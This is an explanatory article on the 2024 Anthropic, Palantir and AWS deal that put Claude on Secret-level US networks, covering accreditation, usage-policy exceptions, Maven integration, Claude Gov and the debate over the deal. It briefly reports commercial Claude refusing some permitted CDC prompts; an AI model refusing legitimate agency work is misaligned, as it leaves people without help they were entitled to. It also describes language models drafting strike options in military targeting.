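# Claude on classified US networks through the 2024 Palantir and AWS partnership

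## What Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced in November 2024

On 7 November 2024, the AI company Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, on classified systems. The agencies would use Claude through a Palantir platform that the Pentagon had cleared for data up to Secret, one level below Top Secret. Anthropic was known for urging caution about AI, and critics in AI ethics and AI safety thought the deal contradicted that. Anthropic and some of its staff defended the deal. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and by late that year the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

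### The three companies

Seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company has a stated public-benefit purpose alongside its duty to stockholders, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of its board. The trade press introduced Anthropic partly through its reputation for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024), a same-day report of the deal, described the company's Constitutional AI, a training method in which one AI system checks and revises another's answers against a written set of values.

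Palantir sells software that brings together an organization's scattered data for analysis. It "has primarily served government and defense customers", according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. Government work was still the larger part of its American business at the time of the deal. Palantir (2026) reported that US commercial revenue first passed US government revenue in the third quarter of 2026, at $984 million against $953 million. Some of its government work is close to combat. Four weeks after the Claude announcement, Palantir partnered with Shield AI, a maker of military drones, to develop autonomous flight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir and Shield AI Partner on AI-Enabled Military Aircraft* (2024). The Palantir product in the Claude deal was its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data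 and workflows.

AWS supplied the cloud. Its parent, Amazon, was also one of Anthropic's main investors and had put in $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and held 14.6% of the company, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). As of 2026, Anthropic has also committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Amazon keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of conflicts of interest with partners who "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Nobody has published how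 the three companies split the proceeds of the 2024 arrangement, but Amazon stood to gain both as the host and as a part-owner of Anthropic.

### The press release

Anthropic and Palantir offered agencies "access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 family of models on AWS". Claude had already become available in AIP earlier in November. They said customers would use AIP with support from Amazon SageMaker, the AWS service for hosting machine-learning models, in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6.

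The companies listed five kinds of work for Claude:

- processing large amounts of complex data quickly
- drawing out "data driven insights"
- identifying patterns and trends
- streamlining the review and preparation of documents
- helping officials "make more informed decisions in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities"

The first four uses are ordinary desk work for an intelligence analyst, and a civilian ministry could want the same. The fifth, helping with time-sensitive decisions, is harder to classify. In a defense agency, such a decision might concern a convoy's route or an air strike, and the companies gave no example. Their promise about officials' authority is the only line in the announcement about human control. It leaves the final decision with a person, but the companies did not say how heavily that person may rely on Claude's output or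 how long they must spend checking it, and they described no technical control that would enforce the promise.

The three companies' executives promoted the deal a little differently, and only Palantir's used the language of military advantage. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promised "the next generation of decision advantage" for agencies' "most critical missions" and called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, spoke of "responsible AI solutions", better intelligence analysis and more efficient departments. Dave Levy, who ran AWS's public-sector business, spoke of innovation and security.

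Sankar also supplied the announcement's only performance figures. One American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude to automate much of its underwriting, cutting a two-week process to three hours. Sankar offered "this same asymmetric AI advantage to the U.S. government and its allies". The insurer's results are weak evidence for similar gains in intelligence work, where the records are messier and a wrong answer can do far more harm than a mispriced policy. The mention of allies is also odd, because everything else in the announcement concerned American agencies.

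Anthropic dates its military work from before this announcement. In June 2024 it put two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, on sale in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community and in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government customers. During the 2026 dispute, it wrote that it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024" and had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. The June notice was about where agencies could obtain Claude, while in November the companies described a working product that combined Claude with Palantir's tools.

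Other AI developers were also moving into US national security work that autumn. Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors on 4 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named Palantir and AWS among Meta's partners, although Mobile World Live noted that Meta's standing rules prohibited military and espionage uses of Llama. OpenAI (2024) had already set out its terms for national security work on 24 October, including a ban on developing weapons. On 4 December, it joined the defense contractor Anduril in a project to detect and respond to hostile drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) mentioned that project alongside the Anthropic deal.

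### What Impact Level 6 covers

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by "impact level", which combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access to it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, writes the security requirements for each level. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 of an older six-level scheme into the ones above them but kept the old numbers, according to *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a DISA briefing (Rice, 2018). Rice compared the four levels as follows.

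| Impact level | Information | Connection | Separation from other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public, or not critical to a mission | Internet | Virtual only, in a cloud open to the public |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, meaning material that is sensitive but not classified | The department's unclassified network, through a controlled gateway | Strong virtual separation, in a more limited community |
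| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | The department's unclassified network, through a controlled gateway | Federal customers only, physically apart from non-federal systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret data | Federal customers only, physically apart from non-federal and unclassified systems |

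Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes a service off the unclassified network. The provider's staff must be US citizens with a Secret clearance. The department's wording as of August 2025, which STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, also requires the provider to use dedicated infrastructure in buildings approved for classified work at that level or higher.

Level 6 is the highest level on this scale, which does not cover Top Secret information. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) limits its requirements to data "up to and including SECRET" and leaves anything above that to other policies. Palantir's accreditation therefore did not permit it to run Claude on Top Secret data. An agency that wanted this would have needed a separate approval.

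Anthropic and Palantir wrote that Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies to receive the accreditation, but as Rice explained, DISA authorizes a particular cloud service, not the company that sells it. An official on the customer's side must then approve each application that runs on the service and accept the remaining risk. The customer can reuse DISA's approval, which makes this second step faster, and AWS presents this as a main benefit to defense customers. That helps explain why a young AI company would want Palantir and AWS as partners. The criteria in Rice's comparison cover where data is stored, who can access it and which network carries it. They don't cover whether a language model's answers are accurate or what an agency uses those answers for.

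### The rules on use

Any limits on how agencies used Claude had to come from law, the agencies' own policies or Anthropic. The November announcement does not mention Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. Outsiders believed that terms from five months earlier applied.

In June 2024, when Anthropic announced that Claude was available in the government marketplaces, it also disclosed "a set of contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions permitted "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as work against human traffickers, the detection of secret influence or sabotage operations, and "providing warning in advance of potential military activities", which Anthropic hoped would leave time for diplomacy. All other restrictions would remain, including those on "disinformation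 campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations".

On a plain reading, an analyst could ask Claude to search foreign reports for signs that an army was massing near a border, but not to help design or fire a missile. Much military work falls between those two uses, and the later argument over the exceptions was largely about that work.

The June list does not mention domestic surveillance, but it gave only examples, and Anthropic had kept every restriction that it did not expressly lift. The help-center version of the same rules, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), includes domestic surveillance among the uses that stay prohibited. That page is dated March 2026, during Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but press coverage of the Palantir deal in November 2024 had already listed domestic surveillance as a prohibited use.

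Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are. All the models in the November announcement were at that level, so the condition had little effect in 2024, but it would start to matter once Anthropic released a model that it placed at a higher level.

The help-center text also lists what Anthropic weighs before it grants an exception:

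- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- its willingness to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Anthropic weighs these considerations itself, and none has a minimum threshold. The wording gives the company more discretion than the June notice might suggest. Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" wherever it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate, and foreign intelligence analysis is only an example of what it may allow. The next sentence keeps all the other restrictions in force. A reader could take the passage as one narrow exception or as a general power to negotiate, with foreign intelligence analysis as an example.

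### What the companies did not disclose

Anthropic and Palantir did not name any agency that was using Claude or had agreed to use it. They also did not give a price, duration or number of users, or explain whether an agency would sign anything with Anthropic or deal only with Palantir. The word "contract" appears only in Palantir's standard notice to investors, which lists the contract's amount and terms, and the customer's ability to change or end it, among the things that might not turn out as expected.

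That last omission matters because the exceptions were contractual. Anthropic had described them as terms in its agreements with chosen agencies, but here a contractor stood between the company and the agency. Anthropic's limits had to appear either in whatever the agency signed or in the agreement between Anthropic and Palantir, and the companies published neither text. Outsiders could therefore compare later reports of how the military used Claude only with what Anthropic had announced in June 2024, not with the binding terms.

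## How Claude ran inside Palantir's classified platform

The contracts behind the deal are secret, but the companies' announcements and a later court case reveal enough to follow an analyst's question to Claude and back. The arrangement had five parts:

1. Anthropic trained a Claude model and handed over a copy.
2. AWS supplied the computers, and Palantir ran an accredited environment on top of them.
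3. Amazon SageMaker kept the model running, passed prompts to it and returned its answers.
4. Palantir's AIP connected the model to the agency's own records.
5. An analyst at the agency asked a question and decided what to do with the answer.

Anthropic's part is the best documented, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 after the government barred its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The deployed model is static, so Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to improve it. Before each new model is deployed, the cloud provider and the Pentagon run their own security tests and try it on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does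 not supervise the tests. This account relies on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. It describes the practice up to 2026, and it is an inference that AWS, Palantir and the Pentagon handled the first Claude 3 models the same way.

It is less clear where Palantir's part ended and Amazon's began. Anthropic and Palantir placed Claude in Palantir's accredited environment, "supported by AWS". Palantir had won that accreditation two years earlier for a new "Secret Region" of its federal cloud, when only Microsoft and AWS also had one (Palantir, 2022). Palantir therefore operated the accredited environment, and AWS ran the infrastructure under it. But SageMaker is an AWS service, and AWS had its own accreditation, so Palantir's software may have sent prompts to a copy of Claude on Amazon's side, or the whole exchange may have stayed within Palantir's environment.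 An analyst would not notice the difference, and either way the prompts should have stayed on systems accredited for Secret data.

Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the classified configuration, so the details of how Claude ran inside AIP are mostly inferred. A language model can't use an agency's files unless other software supplies them. AIP probably searched the records that the analyst had permission to read and added the relevant ones to the prompt, as products of this kind usually do. AI News described guardrails in AIP and a secure digital record of what operators and the AI did. Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, a public list of the models available in AIP, has government columns only for Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, so it doesn't show which versions of Claude ran at level 6.

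The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". At least some of the limits on military use were therefore in an agreement between Anthropic and a contractor.

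### A worked example: the tank in the field

In April 2023, Palantir released a video demonstrating AIP's military use, which Straight Arrow News covered in *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. The video is sales material and predates the Claude deal by 18 months. The language models in it were Dolly, Flan-T5 and GPT-NeoX, according to *A military chatbot can create battle plans*. These were much weaker than Claude, but the video still shows how AIP divides the work.

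In the fictional scenario, an operator monitoring Eastern Europe gets an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometers from friendly forces. When the operator asks for more details, AIP displays satellite imagery, and an object-detection model (computer-vision software trained to recognize things such as vehicles) locates an enemy tank. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region, requests sharper imagery and has AIP send a surveillance drone, whose video confirms the tank. The operator then tells AIP to "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment". AIP proposes an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and a commander chooses one.

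| Step | Computer vision | Language model | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the tank | Locates it in the satellite image | Turns the operator's request into a search | Reads the alert and asks for details |
| Checking | None shown | Turns the instruction into a task for the drone | Watches the video and confirms the tank |
| Planning | None | Drafts three courses of action | Compares them and passes them up |
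| Deciding | None | None | The commander chooses |

If Claude were the language model, AIP would send it the request for three options through SageMaker and receive the draft the same way.

The commander keeps the final decision, as the companies promised in 2024, but chooses from a list that software wrote. If the model leaves out a fourth option, such as waiting, the commander may never think of it. If the object detector mistakes a tractor for a tank and the operator misses the error, the language model will write three equally fluent plans for attacking it. AIP's record of actions would not prevent the strike, though it would help investigators trace the mistake later.

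Specialized models detect the objects in the Pentagon's main targeting system, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Claude could have done some of the visual work as well, since Palantir's *Support for Claude 3 Sonnet LLM now available* noted that the model could handle images in the commercial version of AIP.

### How Claude became part of Maven

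That system is the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew under pressure from employees. Palantir then took over.

Palantir expanded Maven from a video tool into a system that now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies possible targets, matches them with weapons and friendly units, and assesses the damage after a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders had to consult separately. In September 2024, two months before the Claude announcement, Palantir disclosed an Army contract worth up to almost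 $100 million over five years to improve Maven.

Claude reached Maven through AIP. Palantir had built AIP into Maven so that users could ask questions about operational data in ordinary language, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. A further agreement in June 2024 brought other companies' products into both systems. Once Palantir offered Claude in AIP at the Secret level, adding it to Maven probably took little extra work. Klare dates this to late 2024, which fits that sequence, although Anthropic and Palantir did not mention Maven in their announcement.

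Sources agree less about what Claude did there. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One calls Claude an add-on. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than large language models, and AIP offered other models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude helped Maven's other models and tools work together, like a sophisticated interface, and did not recommend targets directly.

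These accounts are partly compatible, since Klare describes what the whole system produces, not which component produces it. But "interface" may understate what a language model does. An ordinary menu sorts a list by the column an officer picks, while a model asked for the most important radar sites has to interpret "important", which affects which site the officer looks at first. How much this mattered depends on whether Claude did the ranking itself or passed the request to an older tool with fixed criteria, which is unclear from the public accounts.

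The Pentagon's effort to remove Claude gives some idea of how deeply it was embedded. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes an unnamed Pentagon source who predicted in February 2026 that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. In June, MeriTalk reported, Michael said that the department was about two-thirds of the way through the move and that the alternatives were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to make the change sound easy. Even so, the timetable suggests that the Pentagon could replace Claude, but that doing so took months because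 so much work relied on it. The two-thirds figure covers the whole department, and replacing Claude in Maven may have been easier or harder than average.

### Wider access in 2025

During 2025, government users gained several new ways to use Claude, some of them unrelated to classified work. In April, Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir program that lets software companies sell to the government from Palantir's accredited environment instead of building their own. FedStart made Claude available on Google Cloud for unclassified work at Impact Level 5. In June, the government approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, as Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced. An agency could now use Claude for unclassified work without adopting AIP.

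Claude Gov, by contrast, was a change to the model. The Pentagon had used these versions through partners' platforms since March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced them. Only people who work in classified environments can use them, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic launches Claude Gov models for national security*. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) listed the improvements:

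- handling of classified material
- understanding of intelligence and defense documents
- detection of languages and dialects
- interpretation of cybersecurity data

Better handling of classified material partly meant fewer refusals. Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. A 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why an agency would want that. The commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this. An intelligence analyst could have the same problem with almost any document about weapons. But this also means that, besides the models in the 2024 announcement, the military now had versions that Anthropic had deliberately made more willing to help with military work.

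In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was Anthropic's first direct agreement with the office, which made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic would first work out possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype service. The agreement did not replace Palantir, since Claude Gov still ran on partners' platforms.

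In early 2026, DISA extended Palantir's level 5 and 6 authorizations to hardware on a customer's premises and at the "tactical edge", meaning close to military operations. The extension covered AIP, among other products. A static model such as Claude could in principle run on that hardware if it were powerful enough, but at the end of February the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

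### Claude on Top Secret systems

Palantir's accreditation stopped at Secret, but two senior officials told Albergotti (2025) that in some cases Claude models were the only top-tier ones cleared for top secret work. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, the resulting article, gives the route as AWS GovCloud. That is doubtful because the GovCloud approval Anthropic announced covered only unclassified work. The officials or the reporter may have confused GovCloud with the separate regions AWS runs for classified data. A likelier route is the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, where Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* listed two models in June 2024.

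Some of the other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic announced that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were using Claude Gov, but "highest level" may refer to the agencies' importance rather than the classification of their data. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Such a clearance lets a company support classified projects but does not accredit a cloud.

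The most specific evidence is Anthropic's claim in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier AI lab to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. This makes the officials' account more believable, but it doesn't show that analysts used Claude daily. Intelligence agencies probably did use Claude on Top Secret material. If so, they did so outside Palantir's level 6 environment.

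### Was Claude the first frontier model on classified networks?

In *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic claims to have been first, but Microsoft has a rival claim. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that in early May 2024 Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud (one cut off from the internet) for US intelligence agencies. The project had taken 18 months, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. Like the deployed Claude, it was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them.

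GPT-4 was therefore running on an isolated government network about a month before June 2024, the earliest date Anthropic gives for its own military work, and six months before the Palantir deal. Microsoft deployed GPT-4 rather than OpenAI, the frontier developer, but Anthropic also only supplied a model, which Palantir and AWS put into service. So OpenAI and Microsoft were ahead of Anthropic and Palantir, whether the credit goes to the model's developer or its operator.

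A better defense of the claim that no other frontier model was on a classified network before Claude is that Microsoft's system was not yet accredited. When Manson reported on it, the intelligence agencies still had to test and approve it. If that took long enough, Claude could have been the first frontier model that analysts used for real classified work. The claim is still wrong if a live but unapproved system counts. If only approved use counts, it depends on when analysts first used each system. Anthropic's June 2024 date does not establish that for Claude, because it is the date the models went on sale.

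## The case for the partnership

Anthropic said little in November 2024 about why a company known for caution should supply the military. It promised agencies better analysis and efficiency, which explains only why they would buy Claude. Dario Amodei made part of the fuller case in essays on his personal website and, during the 2026 dispute, in a company statement. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made another part in November 2024 in *evhub's Shortform*, his running thread on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. Other forum users added two more arguments.

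Hubinger wrote that the views in the post were exclusively his own, but that he had run it by Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic evidently didn't mind it. He added that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright" with its staff about the deal, which had not surprised him.

### Arming democracies

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he does not expect it to favor democracy. If anything, he fears the opposite, because AI is good for propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. A lot therefore depends on who leads when much more powerful AI arrives. In October 2024, a month before the Palantir deal, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure that lead. Its members would protect their AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would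 use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share its other benefits with any country that backed them. He called this an "entente strategy" and his "current guess" at the best approach. He wrote that it would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic considers it important to supply American and allied defense and intelligence agencies because this helps democracies resist autocracies. He also responded to people who hope that defenses against AI weapons and propaganda will emerge anyway. He argued that such defenses would need comparably powerful AI, and that a country that falls behind may never catch up because each generation of AI can help build the next.

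Anthropic took the same position during its dispute with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published by Anthropic on 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. To show that Anthropic meant it, he said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Two days later, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* that Amodei had told CBS News he was on board with 98% to 99% of the military's uses.

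This argument is about AI far more powerful than what the military got in 2024. Amodei has in mind something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", while the November announcement offered Claude 3 and 3.5 for jobs such as preparing documents. To justify starting with those models, he also has to assume that a military that waits for powerful AI before learning to use any AI will be too late. That is plausible, given how slowly Microsoft and Anthropic each got into classified work. But the need for practice is only a reason to start early, and doesn't settle which uses to start with or on what terms.

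The argument also assumes that the democracies will remain democracies, which Amodei doesn't take for granted. He ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He compared an armed democracy to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. Armies and police forces need many people to carry out orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI tools need very few people, so a government could use them to get around that check. Amodei noted that such safeguards were already eroding in some democracies.

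So he argued for supplying AI to democracies for defense, within limits. He thought they should use it in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. He found fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because a democracy might need both to defend itself. He asked for great caution with these uses, and perhaps for oversight from outside the executive branch.

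Critics objected to the strategy on security and moral grounds. One LessWrong user, commenting elsewhere on Hubinger's page, wondered whether Amodei's talk of an entente had helped speed up an international race. The user wanted Anthropic to approach Chinese AI leaders about cooperation, and asked how winning the race would bring lasting security. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. The magazine Current Affairs called the division of countries into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It accused Amodei of handing a terrible power to a government that had just invaded another country.

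The worry about a race is a serious objection to the entente as a whole but a weak one to the Palantir deal. It seems unlikely that Claude 3 changed anyone's plans in Beijing by summarizing reports for American analysts. The complaint in Current Affairs is a stronger objection to the deal because it concerns the actual customer. Amodei's only answer to it is the limits, so his argument supports the partnership only to the extent that those limits hold.

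In June 2026, four months after the government told agencies to stop using Claude, Amodei repeated the argument in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared a country with AI fighting one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and again called for an alliance of democracies. He presented the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible tyrant. The timing suggests that his argument was more than a sales pitch, although Anthropic had also said it wanted to keep working with the government.

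### Engaging the government

Hubinger's argument does not depend on a rivalry with China. He wrote that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously should see the US government as "an extremely important actor to engage with", and that trying to block it from using AI altogether "is not a viable strategy". He thought a company should consider very carefully before crossing some lines, but using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to him.

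Hubinger also criticized people who worry about AI for risking "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which a company has to prevent every possible government misuse of its models as well as catastrophe. He preferred that the company focus on preventing catastrophe. The phrase echoes the journalist Ezra Klein's complaint about "everything-bagel liberalism", in which governments load a project with so many worthy side goals that it fails at its main one.

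A self-described "common critic of Anthropic" agreed with Hubinger and did not think the main risks from AI came from military technology or intelligence analysis. They worried instead that working with the Pentagon might cloud Anthropic's judgment and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account. A second commenter mostly agreed, but thought certain autonomous weapons would make coups and loss of control over AI easier. They still guessed that Anthropic's ban on weapons work was too strict. A third had no objection to the US military and was more worried about ties to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. The distinction is fair, because Hubinger's reasons for serving the government are not reasons for doing so through Palantir, and intelligence agencies could already get Claude from the AWS Marketplace.

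The most careful disagreement came from a commenter who thought the deal would make catastrophe somewhat more likely and gave only about a 15% chance that present-day training methods could be enough to keep powerful AI under control. The commenter argued that if those methods are enough, it will be because training shapes how a model behaves, which would make it a bad idea to train models for lethal or adversarial work. The objection had little force against the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic also sold to ordinary customers. It applies more to Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse military work less often, though reading documents about missiles is still far from lethal work.

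Hubinger's reasoning has two weak points. Engaging the government does not require selling to it. Anthropic's evaluation work with the Department of Energy, for example, gave officials direct experience of Claude without making it part of military operations. Hubinger may also have thought that officials listen more closely to a supplier, but he did not argue for that.

The bagel comparison has a different problem, which is that it treats government misuse as a side issue, separate from catastrophe, while Amodei's own ranking does not. If a democratic government could use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, preventing that is part of preventing catastrophe. Hubinger could reply that intelligence analysis comes nowhere near this, and he would be right about most of it. His defense is therefore good for foreign intelligence work but gets weaker as the uses widen. By February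 2026, Amodei was listing operational planning and cyber operations among national security agencies' uses of Claude.

Some readers doubted from the start that the deal was only about intelligence analysis, because the companies had not said it was limited to that. An Anthropic employee checked internally and replied that the exceptions announced in June 2024 still applied.

### If Anthropic had refused

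A LessWrong user also defended the partnership, writing that without it the government would far more likely start developing its own language models on the National Security Agency's presumably large computing clusters. The user thought opponents were wrongly imagining a government without language models.

One reply was that an NSA model might be better, because the NSA would not sell it to Saudi Arabia and is better than a company at stopping people from leaving with what they know. The commenter also claimed that most people in San Francisco regard work for the NSA as morally gray at best, and that Anthropic would make such work respectable.

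Tao Lin, who thought the partnership was probably good, disputed the premise that the government could not be kept away from good AI for a while. Lin argued that bureaucracy blocks many military projects, and that an old-line contractor could plausibly win an exclusive deal and then hold up military AI for two years or more. The news coverage partly supported this view. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* described the military as slow to adopt AI and unsure that it was worth the money, though it also mentioned a Brookings analysis from March 2024 that found a 1,200% jump in AI-related government contracts.

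If Anthropic had refused, the government would have been more likely to turn to Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI, which were all moving into national security work in 2024, than to the NSA. A refusal would probably not have kept language models off classified networks for long, but it might well have delayed the arrival of a good one. Amodei would consider a two-year delay a serious loss, while someone who expects the military to misuse Claude would see it as time to write rules.

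This argument also conflicts with the one about arming democracies. If other companies would have supplied equally good models just as fast, Anthropic added little to anyone's defense. If it added a lot, refusing would have made a difference, and Anthropic can't excuse the deal by saying that someone else would have signed it. A defender can reconcile the two arguments by claiming that Anthropic's terms mattered more than its model, because the military was going to get a language model anyway and it was better to get one from a supplier that prohibited some uses. That is probably the best version of the argument, but it only works if the prohibitions had an effect in practice.

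### Experience in secure settings

Another forum user suggested, in a one-sentence comment, that Anthropic might gain experience in deploying its models in high-security environments. This argument may appeal to people worried about AI, because a developer's own safeguards offer little protection if a foreign state can steal a powerful model. Another commenter on Hubinger's page asked Anthropic to explain how it planned to secure its models against states. A company that has worked under the government's rules for Secret data might be better prepared to protect them.

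How much Anthropic could learn depended on how much of the work it did, and AWS and Palantir ran the secure systems. Anthropic could still have learned how to prepare a model for a network the company can't access, and how to get its staff and offices cleared. The more valuable lesson would have been how people use and misuse a model when the stakes are high. But a critic in the same discussion pointed out that Anthropic's employees might not be able to see classified use. This is the weakest of the four arguments, and it could hardly justify the deal alone. Anthropic could have learned much the same from secure work unrelated to the military.

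### Whether the defenders had a reason to approve

Stephen Fowler, another LessWrong user, found Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient". Fowler wrote that Hubinger, faced with evidence that might have changed his view of Anthropic, had adopted beliefs that would not put his job at risk. He asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the effects of US intelligence work before deciding that it seemed fine, and what future event would make Hubinger call the partnership a mistake.

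Fowler described a hypothetical case in which the US uses Claude to search social media and phone data and list the people in some country who sympathize with its labor unions. The US then gives the list to a friendly despot, who has tens of thousands of activists and their families tortured to death. The example is extreme but well chosen, because making such a list might count as legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic's exceptions allowed and Hubinger had defended.

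Ben Pace, himself a harsh critic of Anthropic, thought Fowler was asking too much. In Pace's view, it was good for employees of AI companies to discuss criticism at all, and demanding more work from them might put them off. He also found it odd to object here, when Anthropic's leaders had almost never debated leading critics about the much riskier business of building powerful AI, which was making them and their staff rich. Fowler conceded that he had been too confrontational and that Hubinger might need Anthropic's approval for any reply, but he still thought both questions deserved an answer.

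Anyone can check Hubinger's argument without trusting him, so his financial interest matters less there than it does for what he reported as an insider, such as how open Anthropic had been with its staff. A regular critic's agreement carries more weight here because that person had no obvious reason to please the company.

### The charge of hypocrisy

A later defense concerns whether people who worry about AI can hold these views consistently. It arose from the 2026 dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, replied that Andreessen had reduced many separate questions to a choice between more government control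 and less. He said a person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

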